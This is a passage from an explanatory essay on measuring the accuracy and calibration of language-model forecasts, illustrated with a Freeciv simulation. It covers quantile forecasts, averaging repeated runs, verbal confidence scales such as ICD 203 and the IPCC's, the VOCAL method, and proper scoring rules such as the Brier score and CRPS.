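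The model was also far too confident. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so confidence hardly helped to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the baseline. A smaller model in the same family was less accurate but better calibrated, with an error of 0.165.

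Schwager and colleagues then trained the 8B model on about 57,000 examples of the task. Its accuracy rose to 75.8% and its calibration error fell to 0.006. Token probabilities can evidently be very good confidence estimates after a model is trained on the task, though they weren't before training. The test covered two small models, and the comments were mostly in Luxembourgish, which may have made the untrained models do worse than they would in English.

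Token probabilities are hard to use for a question like the one about the Komi treasury, because an amount of gold can take several tokens to write and the researcher would have to follow each possible number token by token. Many companies also hide the probabilities or reveal only the largest few. Because of this, Schwager and colleagues could measure the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (68.7%) but not its calibration.

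Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had earlier compared methods on opinion surveys, and the stated distribution did best there too. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites that result as its reason for asking models to write out percentages instead of using token probabilities or a string of samples. For most current models, then, a stated forecast is the easiest of these options to obtain and the best supported, though its ranges may need widening.

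A model can choose verbal labels as an intermediate step toward a forecast. In *LEAP* (2026), the model reads one piece of evidence at a time and chooses a label for how strongly that evidence supports each possible answer. A program then converts the labels to numbers and combines them into the final forecast. That forecast depends on the number assigned to each label, and the right number for a word like "likely" is far from obvious.

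### From five numbers to a full distribution

Scoring a quantile forecast as a whole requires the chance of every possible amount of gold, which Merrill and colleagues get by joining the five points with straight lines. In the Komi forecast, the chance of ending below 520 gold is 50% and below 640 is 75%. Since 600 is two thirds of the way from 520 to 640, the chance of ending below it is two thirds of the way from 50% to 75%, or about 67%. The chance of ending with more than 600 gold is then about 33%.

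A straight line treats all amounts between two neighbouring quantiles as equally likely. This does little harm in the middle, where the gaps are small. The ends are a bigger problem, because 20% of the probability lies below p10 or above p90 and the forecast doesn't show where. Two forecasters may both write 800 for p90, even if one thinks the Komi could have at most 900 gold and the other sees a real chance of 3,000.

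The five quantiles don't specify the distribution below p10 or above p90, so someone has to decide how to fill in those tails. Extending the outermost lines at the same slope would make the Komi distribution run from about 23 gold to about 907. That would rule out an empty treasury, although the Uyghur treasury was empty at turn 60. Placing the last 10% exactly at 800 would be worse, since it would rule out every larger amount. A model that assigned an 8% chance to a collapse to zero could not express this in five quantiles, because its lowest quantile, p10, would be above zero.

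Researchers could also ask for p1 and p99, but the answers would be hard to check. FBSim covers 55 civilizations, so if a model's p1 values were perfect, on average only about half a civilization would fall below them at any given turn.

### Answers that a program cannot read

Some replies contain no usable forecast. Merrill and colleagues excluded three models from all their analyses for this reason. Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku never produced a readable set of quantiles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite failed more than 30% of the time. For each time-series test, they also excluded any model that gave usable forecasts for fewer than 80% of the series.

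They then tried three more small models to see whether their results held for weaker ones. Mistral-7B gave readable answers for 66% of the epidemic series and Llama-3.1-8B for 69%, so neither qualified. Qwen2.5-7B reached 82% on the epidemic series, but only 42% on real data about house prices and hyperinflation. When a model failed, it usually described a method, with openings like "First, calculate the AR parameters", and never gave the numbers.

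Merrill and colleagues conclude that below a score of about 115 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, models often cannot do the task at all. The models in their study score from 114 to 155. They can answer their main question, whether more capable models make worse forecasts, only within that range.

The floor probably depends as much on following a format as on general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has the lowest score in the study, met the 80% requirement on every test, while Llama-3.1-8B scores slightly higher and met it on none. Strong models can also miss the requirement. Grok 4, with a score of 147, had usable forecasts for only 19% of the measles series, either because its answers were unreadable or because the run was incomplete.

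Missing answers can also distort the score of a model that stays in the comparison. Hobor and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Reasoner a small allowance of text for its reasoning, and on 89% of the 400 questions it used up the allowance before answering. Its typical error on the 45 or so questions it did answer was 5.9%. With a larger allowance it answered every question, and its typical error was 24.2%. The first error was lower because the questions the model had managed to answer were easier, so comparing the two errors alone would wrongly suggest that less reasoning made it more accurate.

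Researchers can reasonably handle missing answers in two ways. They can fill each gap with a simple forecast such as the base rate, which makes failures count against the model. Or they can compare models only on questions that all of them answered, which is fair between models but may remove the hardest questions. Either way, readers need to know how many answers were missing.

A program can also repair faulty answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting models, replaces negative probabilities with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. But it accepts only exact matches for the names of outcomes, so a model could lose a good forecast by writing "the Komi" when the listed name is "Komi".

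### Longer reasoning and written reasons

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. The measured effects of more reasoning on forecasts are mostly small. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 at high reasoning effort and 0.188 at minimal effort, with a margin of error of about 0.006 on each.

Effort made more difference in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. At low effort, the performance of a version that searched the web and reasoned freely dropped markedly, while that of a version that had to break each question into set steps declined much less. Effort may have mattered more in this test because GPT-5.4 had to decide what to look for, whereas GPT-5 had received the relevant news and market prices in its prompt. FBSim is closer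 to the GPT-5 test, since the report contains everything the model will learn about the world.

Merrill and colleagues ran their time-series tests with reasoning at its lowest setting for most models. To check whether this had affected the results, they let three of the strongest models reason more about 300 measles outbreaks. The models' average errors changed by less than 5% for forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead. GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks, so more reasoning may help with nearer forecasts.

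Longer reasoning can make answers worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess the confidence labels that climate experts had attached to statements. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning and peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 192 reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell to 35.7% with a limit of 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Hobor and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. The models they tested gave wider ranges when they reasoned more, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often.

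Asking for an explanation before the number has a similarly weak effect. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* also tested a prompt that asked models to go through their sources, evidence and uncertainties before forecasting. Across twelve model versions, the changes in Brier score ranged from −0.019 to +0.014, and none was statistically significant.

One reason may be that a model can write down a good argument and then give a forecast that doesn't reflect it. Merrill and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s. The model wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but extrapolated the trend anyway, and its middle values were about seven million times too high. The written reasons are still useful to a researcher because they show that the model had considered the right possibility.

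### Averaging repeated forecasts

A model that answers the same question twice will often give two different numbers. Averaging several answers removes some of this noise, and the gain follows from simple algebra. If the forecasts are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, their average is *p̄*, and the outcome *y* is 0 or 1, then:

average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

The average Brier score of forecasts from separate runs equals the Brier score of their averaged forecast plus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80% for an event that happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the runs do on average, but averaging gains nothing if all the runs agree, and it cannot remove an error that they share.

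Combining several runs produces modest but consistent gains. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By the formula, a gain of that size corresponds to runs that typically lie about ten percentage points from their average. The averaged forecasts were also more coherent, in that the chances of an event and of its opposite came much closer to adding up to 100%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that taking the median of five runs improved one model's score by less, from 0.166 to 0.161.

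Different models often make similar mistakes, so combining their forecasts may help little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches and gained little over the average single model, because the forecasts were so similar. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models' forecasts scored 0.219, about the same as the best single model's 0.217.

More elaborate methods can improve forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten forecasts and gives them to a supervising model. A single forecast scored 0.120, where lower is better. The supervisor scored 0.119 when it simply picked the forecast it rated best, and 0.113 when it searched for facts to settle the disagreements between forecasts. The system then moves its forecasts away from 50%, so that 70% becomes about 81%, because its averages had tended to be too close to 50%. The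 same adjustment would make the forecasts of an already overconfident model worse.

Quantile forecasts can be averaged in two ways, and the choice matters most when runs disagree. Suppose one run forecasts that the Komi will lose a war and gives a range of 100 to 300 gold, while another forecasts peace and gives 700 to 900. Averaging the low ends and the high ends separately gives 400 to 600, which is unlikely under both forecasts. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both possibilities, with one peak around 200 gold and another around 800.

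## What confidence labels mean

A forecaster can also attach a label to a forecast, such as "probably" or "high confidence". A model might write that the Komi will "probably" have more than 400 gold at turn 90 and that its confidence in this is "moderate". Here "probably" describes how likely the event is, and "moderate" describes how well founded that estimate is. People often use the same words for both, so a reader can't always tell which one a forecaster means.

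Someone who has examined an ordinary coin and puts the chance of heads at 50% has good reason to trust that figure, so "50%, high confidence" is a sensible forecast. If a coin may be weighted, but nobody knows in which direction or by how much, the chance of heads on the first flip is still 50% because no evidence favours either side. The estimate then rests on ignorance of the coin rather than on an examination of it.

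Both forecasts get the same Brier score on the first flip, but the two forecasters should respond differently to evidence. After ten heads in a row, the first forecaster should stay near 50%. The second, if they began by treating every possible weighting of the stranger's coin as equally plausible, should now put the chance of another head at 11/12, or 92%. Over 100 flips, the ordinary coin has about a 96% chance of landing heads between 40 and 60 times, while every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely for the stranger's coin under the second forecaster's starting assumption. Confidence therefore matters most to someone who will rely on the same estimate many times, or who could wait for more information before acting.

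If researchers replay a saved Freeciv game a hundred times and war breaks out in 50 of the replays, they can forecast war at 50% with high confidence. A model given only the world report might also forecast 50%, but it should assign that number low confidence because the report doesn't show where the neighbouring army is.

### The intelligence and climate scales

US intelligence analysts and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, follow written rules for keeping probability and confidence separate. The analysts use Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The IPCC uses the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Each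 set of rules divides probability into seven main steps.

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
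| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. The IPCC ranges also overlap, unlike those in ICD 203, so an IPCC author can call an event with a 97% chance either "likely" or "very likely". If 95% of the events that a forecaster called "likely" happened, the forecaster used the word correctly by the IPCC scale but was too cautious by the ICD 203 scale.

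Both systems have a separate scale for confidence. An intelligence analyst's confidence depends on the logic behind the judgment, the quantity and quality of the source material, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, so they cannot write "we have high confidence that an attack is likely".

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to describe the state of the evidence when they don't know how likely an outcome is, instead of writing "about as likely as not".

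IPCC authors should normally give a probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. In an IPCC report, "likely" with no stated confidence therefore implies that the estimate has a solid basis. Readers can't assume this about a language model's "likely" unless the prompt sets the same rule.

The IPCC used to define its confidence levels with both words and numbers. IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) explains that the 2010 rules kept only the words. An outside review in 2010 had advised the panel not to use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

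Keeping the two apart has proved hard in practice. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, the intelligence directive never defined what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence require. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of their sources, but some also considered how many assumptions they had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, cites similar criticism that IPCC authors had applied their rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear.

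The National Intelligence University paper calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable". In one of its examples, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is reasonable with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly will invade" makes no sense with low confidence. That seems right for an invasion, since nobody should be nearly certain of such an unusual event on thin evidence, but it does not hold for every extreme probability. Someone who knows nothing about the two countries can still put the chance of an invasion tomorrow below 1%, because very few countries invade a neighbour on any given day. When evidence is thin, a forecast should move toward the base rate, which may be far from 50%.

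If a researcher asks a model only for "low, medium or high confidence", the answers will be hard to interpret. "Low" may mean that the event is improbable, or that the model had little evidence. Asking for a probability and a separate rating of the evidence avoids this confusion, though the researcher still has to define each rating.

### Three meanings of one label

Even a label that is clearly about probability can have three different meanings. Suppose a prompt defines "very likely" as a chance between 80% and 95%. The model uses the phrase for dozens of claims about the Komi and their neighbours, and 60% of those claims come true.

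| Meaning of "very likely" | How to find it out | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The range that the prompt defined | Read the prompt | 80–95% |
| The number that a reader takes from it | Ask readers | About 85% on average |
| How often claims with this label come true | Count the outcomes | 60% |

The reader's figure comes from human ratings that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected from earlier studies. The other two figures are invented. Outcomes can test only the third meaning. The range in the prompt is a convention, and no number of games could show that a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 75% is wrong. But someone who acts on these forecasts as if each had an 85% chance of being right will be wrong far more often than expected, even though the reader and the prompt agree.

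An average also doesn't show how much readers differ. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are serious. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A reader might therefore take "likely" to mean a higher chance in a forecast that a civilization will collapse than in a forecast that it will build a library.

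People also choose these words for social reasons. They hedge to be polite, especially to a superior, and use strong words to persuade. Language models learn from text written for these purposes, so a "might" in a model's answer could be a habit of style that has little to do with how likely the answer is to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the strength of the models' phrasing matched the correctness of their answers perfectly, but in others the more assured answers were more often wrong.

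### How models turn words into numbers

Researchers can also measure the second meaning, the number a reader takes from a label, with a language model as the reader. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked how probable an event described by each was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every model answered ten times per expression, first with only a number and then, in a second version of the test, with a number and a short explanation. The comparison figures for people came from a review by Mosteller and Youtz that combined 20 studies.

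On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. People have long disagreed about it too, with some taking it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

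Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive words such as "likely" and negative words such as "unlikely". The abstract mentions only the negative words, but the evidence that they differ from the positive ones is weak. With the bare-number prompt, the upward shift averaged 2.1 points more for negative words, a borderline statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

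As a result, models give opposite words more consistent probabilities than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their percentages would add up to 100, but people's add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. People therefore infer different probabilities depending on whether a forecaster calls an outcome likely or its opposite unlikely. A reader who takes "likely" as 70% and "unlikely" as 15% would infer a 70% chance of survival from "the Komi are likely to survive" but 85% from "the Komi are unlikely to fall."

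Explaining the answer made most models' ratings more self-consistent but no closer to people's. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50 and at least once at 90. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1 because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave the model a number and asked for a word that described it. In a separate request, they gave the word back and asked for a number. If 73 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 2. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

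A model that ignored the question and always ended at 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it has only a few words to choose from. If *k* words divide the scale evenly, each covers 100/*k* points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 ended on 15 different numbers, so its average error could not be much below 1.7.

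| Model | Average error after number → word → number |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family. Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, and one, Mistral-7B, gave answers indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who asks a model like that for labels and then converts them to numbers will lose most of the information in the forecast.

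A self-consistent model may still use words differently from people. It could convert 73 to a word and that word back to 75 every time, even if people take the word to mean 50. The test also used words without attaching them to an event. Belem and colleagues, whose earlier work Petridis and colleagues cite, found that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it treats the accompanying statement as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. Researchers who use one model to convert another's labels into numbers therefore risk mixing in the converting model's assessment of the forecast.

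### VOCAL: fitting numbers to a model's own record

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes three common ways to turn a model's hedging into numbers. Researchers can look up the words in a table of human ratings, have another model judge them in context, or learn the numbers from a sample of answers they have already graded. Duan and colleagues' VOCAL method uses the third approach.

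The researchers started from a table of human ratings for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. In the table, "toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" has a value of 0.99. They asked models to answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge and to include such expressions in their answers. If an answer contained several expressions, they averaged the values.

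VOCAL ignores the human ratings and looks for the numbers that best match the model's successes and failures. For each answer, let *c* be the average number for its expressions, and let *z* be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. VOCAL chooses the numbers that make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = −*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

A wrong answer has a penalty of 2.30 when *c* = 0.9 and 0.92 when *c* = 0.6, while a right answer with *c* = 0.9 has a penalty of 0.11. The method therefore lowers the number for any expression that often accompanies mistakes. If every answer contained exactly one expression, the best number for each expression would be the share of answers containing it that were right. VOCAL in effect extends this tally to answers with several expressions.

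Rare expressions are a problem for any tally. If a model writes "faint chance" twice and is right both times, the best fit is 1.0, which is absurd. VOCAL therefore adds a second penalty when similar expressions get different numbers:

smoothing penalty = *γ* × sum over pairs of *W* × (difference between their numbers)²

Here *W* is the similarity between two expressions, and *γ* controls the strength of the smoothing. Duan and colleagues set *γ* to 0.005. A rare expression has little evidence of its own, so the values of similar expressions largely determine its value.

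The weak point is the similarity measure, which depends on the short sequences two expressions share and not on their meaning. If these are sequences of three letters, as they would have to be for single words, then "likely" has a similarity of 0.67 with "unlikely" and zero with "probable". The smoothing then pulls opposites together but not synonyms. Because *γ* is so small, this may not matter for common words, but it could distort the rare ones that the smoothing is meant to help.

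To compare VOCAL with the human table, Duan and colleagues took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and measured how often the right one had the higher number. Guessing would score 0.5. With the human table, GPT-4o scored 0.41 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so its wrong answers tended to carry the more confident wording. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6, which is still modest because the wrong answer gets the higher number in about four pairs out of ten. Gains were smaller on other question sets. In an initial test, the human table did beat guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

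The fitted numbers for GPT-4o on science questions are probably not probabilities. "Likely" gets 0 and "very likely" 0.355, while people rate them at 0.655 and 0.853. All eleven fitted values that Duan and colleagues list are whole multiples of 1/31 (0.355 is 11/31, for example, and 0.677 is 21/31), as they would be if values with two decimals that span a range of 0.31 were stretched to fill the scale from 0 to 1. If the values were rescaled this way, the zero means that "likely" had the lowest value on the list, not that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it used the word. The order would still be of interest, since "I think" apparently went with right answers more often than "very likely" did.

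Duan and colleagues tested VOCAL on questions with known answers, where the only uncertainty is whether the model answered correctly. Forecasts are also uncertain because the events have not happened yet. The same fitting procedure would still work for forecasts, and a simulation can supply the marked examples it needs. When Duan and colleagues increased the number of examples from 100 to 500, the score improved from about 0.52 to 0.60.

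### Self-rated confidence in football forecasts

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the seven models stated probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in each World Cup match, and separately rated their overall confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers defined this rating as a general self-assessment, so a rating of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance that the favoured result would occur.

Different models used the scale differently, so the researchers ranked each rating only against others from the same model, with the same prompt and the same access to web search, and then compared the groups. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three possible results, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of one third for each result scores 0.667. The average score fell from 0.620 in the lowest confidence group to 0.423 in the highest, and the share of matches in which the result forecast as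 most likely occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%.

Forecasts with higher confidence ratings clearly scored better, but it is less clear that the ratings added any information to the probabilities. Forecasts of matches with an obvious favourite score better on average, regardless of any confidence rating. A calibrated forecaster can expect a score of 0.625 when giving one result 50% and the others 25% each, and 0.43 when giving the favourite 73% and the others 13.5% each. The lowest and highest confidence groups had almost these scores, so the models may have just reported more confidence when a match looked one-sided.

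To find out whether the ratings also reflect the quality of the evidence, researchers would have to compare matches in which a model gave the same probabilities but different confidence. If the higher-confidence forecasts still scored better, the ratings would contain information that the probabilities don't. Without that comparison, a user can treat a high rating as a sign of an easier match but can't read it as a percentage or compare it between models.

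### Confidence targets from human crowds

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, judge a model's confidence against a target they derive from people's forecasts. Their benchmark, FOReCAst, has 2,256 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. They argue that the true probability of an election result or a technical breakthrough is usually unknowable, and that the crowd's view is the best available substitute.

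For a yes-or-no question, they take the last probability *P* that the crowd gave to the outcome that eventually occurred, and convert it into a target:

target = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = log₂(*P* / 0.5)

If the crowd gave that outcome a 10% chance, the target is 0.09; at 50% it is 0.5, and at 90% it is 0.70. Even if the crowd was certain and right, the target is only 0.73. The model's score is the squared difference between its confidence and this target.

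This score has little to do with how often a model is right. If a model is 90% confident in an outcome that the crowd gives 10%, and the model is right, its confidence is 0.81 above the target and it gets a heavy penalty of 0.66. The target also depends on the outcome, so nobody could calculate it beforehand, even if they knew the crowd's forecast. The crowd's last forecast comes just before the question closes, when people may know far more than a model whose training data ended long before.

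Yuan and colleagues tested only old and small models, from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, so their results provide little evidence about current ones. In a simulation, researchers can estimate the true probability from replays of the saved game, so they don't need a crowd as a substitute for it.

### Counting how often a label comes true

The most direct way to check a confidence label is to collect every claim that carries it and count how many came true. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no forecasting questions about Freeciv games and labels 40 of its answers "high confidence". If 26 of those are right, "high confidence" has meant 65% in practice.

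Forty claims is a small sample, and another 40 would probably give a different figure. A 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 78%, so the record can't show whether the true rate is close to one half or close to four in five.

If the prompt had defined "high confidence" as a chance of 80% or more, the whole interval would lie below that threshold. If each claim had exactly an 80% chance, a result of 26 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time, and higher chances would make it even less likely. The record would therefore be fairly strong evidence that this model, on questions like these, applies the label to claims that don't meet that definition.

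That conclusion assumes that the 40 claims are independent, but they are not, because they concern the same few civilizations. If they provide only as much evidence as 10 independent claims, the interval widens to roughly 35% to 86%, which no longer rules out 80%.

The count also doesn't show why the model fell short. The model may have been overconfident, or it may have used "high" in its everyday sense instead of the defined one. Asking for a number next to the label would help to separate these explanations. If the model writes "high" next to 65%, it judged the chances well but used the wrong label, whereas 85% would mean it was overconfident.

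The label may still be useful if it ranks claims correctly, for example if the same model's "medium" claims come true 45% of the time and its "low" claims 25%. A reader who knows the model's record can then take "high" to mean 65%, at least for similar questions and the same version of the model. Whether 65% is impressive depends on the base rate. It would be a good result for events that happen in 10% of cases, but a poor one if always answering "no" would have been right 70% of the time.

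If "high confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence, as it does for intelligence analysts, the count is the wrong test. A forecaster who correctly says "50%, high confidence" for heads on each of 40 fair coin flips should see only about 20 heads. Researchers can instead compare each stated probability with how often the event happens when they replay the saved game. An event the model rated "50%, high confidence" should happen in about half of the replays of each game, while one it rated "50%, low confidence" might happen in 10% of the replays of one game and 90% of another. If the high-confidence probabilities are no closer to the replay frequencies than the low-confidence ones, the model's ratings of its own evidence carry no information.

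## Scoring accuracy against held-out outcomes

When the game reaches the turn a question is about, a program scores the forecast against the held-out outcome. If the scoring formula is bad, a model can improve its score by giving a forecast that differs from its actual estimate.

Suppose the true chance that the Komi are at war on turn 90 is 60%. Researchers might penalise each forecast by its distance from the outcome, counting war as 1 and peace as 0. A forecast of 60% then receives a penalty of 0.4 if there is war and 0.6 if there is peace, which averages 0.48. A forecast of 100% receives a penalty of 0 if there is war and 1 if there is peace, which averages 0.40, so this formula encourages exaggerated forecasts.

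The Brier score squares the distance, and that removes the incentive. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*:

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 60%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%.

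A score is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a count of right and wrong answers as an example of a score that is proper but not strictly proper. The count depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

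### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the same example, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.67, and stating 90% gives 0.98. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Chance stated for an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
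|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the Brier and logarithmic scores as sums over thresholds. If many people use the same forecast, and each acts when the stated chance exceeds their own threshold, both scores add up the losses from their wrong decisions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice when the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters.

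The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank forecasters differently. Suppose a civilization collapses in 1 game out of 100, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 20%. Their average Brier scores are 0.010 and 0.046, so the first looks better. But the second looks better on the logarithmic score, where it averages 0.24 and the first's score is infinite after a single collapse. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the general point that proper scores need not rank forecasters in the same order when none of them is perfect.

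Researchers often limit the penalty so that one answer can't decide the whole comparison. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study that trains language models to forecast events, limits it to 6.9 by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when comparing a model's logarithmic score with a crowd's. In the collapse example, this limit would give the forecaster who always says 0% an average score of 0.07, better than the other forecaster's 0.24. The limit can also weaken the incentive to be honest. If it applies only to the probability of what happened, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.2% chance gets a slightly better expected score by stating zero.

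*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if events are independent, a forecaster's logarithmic scores add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the full set of actual outcomes. The forecaster with the lowest total therefore assigned those outcomes the highest joint probability.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores may matter less for training a model than for ranking several. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports three training runs for each score, using that score as the reward. The models trained on the logarithmic score did slightly better on average, even when judged by the Brier score, and the two groups were equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Brier scores varied from 0.1635 to 0.1682 among the Brier-trained models, so the slight difference between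 the groups could be chance.

### Pinball loss and CRPS

Numerical forecasts need a different formula, because a forecaster who gives a p90 of 900 gold isn't predicting that the treasury will hold 900. The pinball loss scores a single quantile, where the level is 0.9 for p90:

- if the outcome is above the stated value, loss = level × (outcome − value)
- if the outcome is below it, loss = (1 − level) × (value − outcome)

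For p90, the penalty per unit of error is nine times as large when the outcome is above the stated value as when it is below.

| Stated p90 | Loss if the treasury ends at 200 | Loss if it ends at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 540 |
| 900 | 70 | 90 |

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the better p90 depends on how likely the larger one is. With exactly a 10% chance of 1,000 gold, both values have an average penalty of 72. If the chance is higher, 900 is better, and if it is lower, 400 is better. The forecaster therefore does best by giving a value that the outcome really has a 10% chance of exceeding.

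If the Komi treasury ends at 540, the earlier forecast (150, 340, 520, 640 and 800) has losses of 39, 50, 10, 25 and 26, which average 30. Doubling the average approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), giving 60 gold. Li and colleagues use this approximation in their Freeciv benchmark.

Merrill and colleagues compute CRPS from the full curve that joins the five points. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast chance that the outcome is at most *z*:

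CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − [1 if *z* ≥ outcome, otherwise 0])² d*z*

The expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the question "Will the treasury hold at most *z* gold?" At 600 gold the forecast chance is 67% and the answer is yes, so the Brier score is 0.11. At 400 gold the chance is 33% and the answer is no, which also gives 0.11. If the outermost lines continue at the same slope, adding up these scores over every possible amount gives about 57 gold, close to the 60 from the shortcut.

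The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome. A model that put all its probability on 520 would have scored 20, better than the model that gave a range. But if the treasury had ended at 200, the single number would have scored 320 and the range about 176.

### How one threshold can miss a bad forecast

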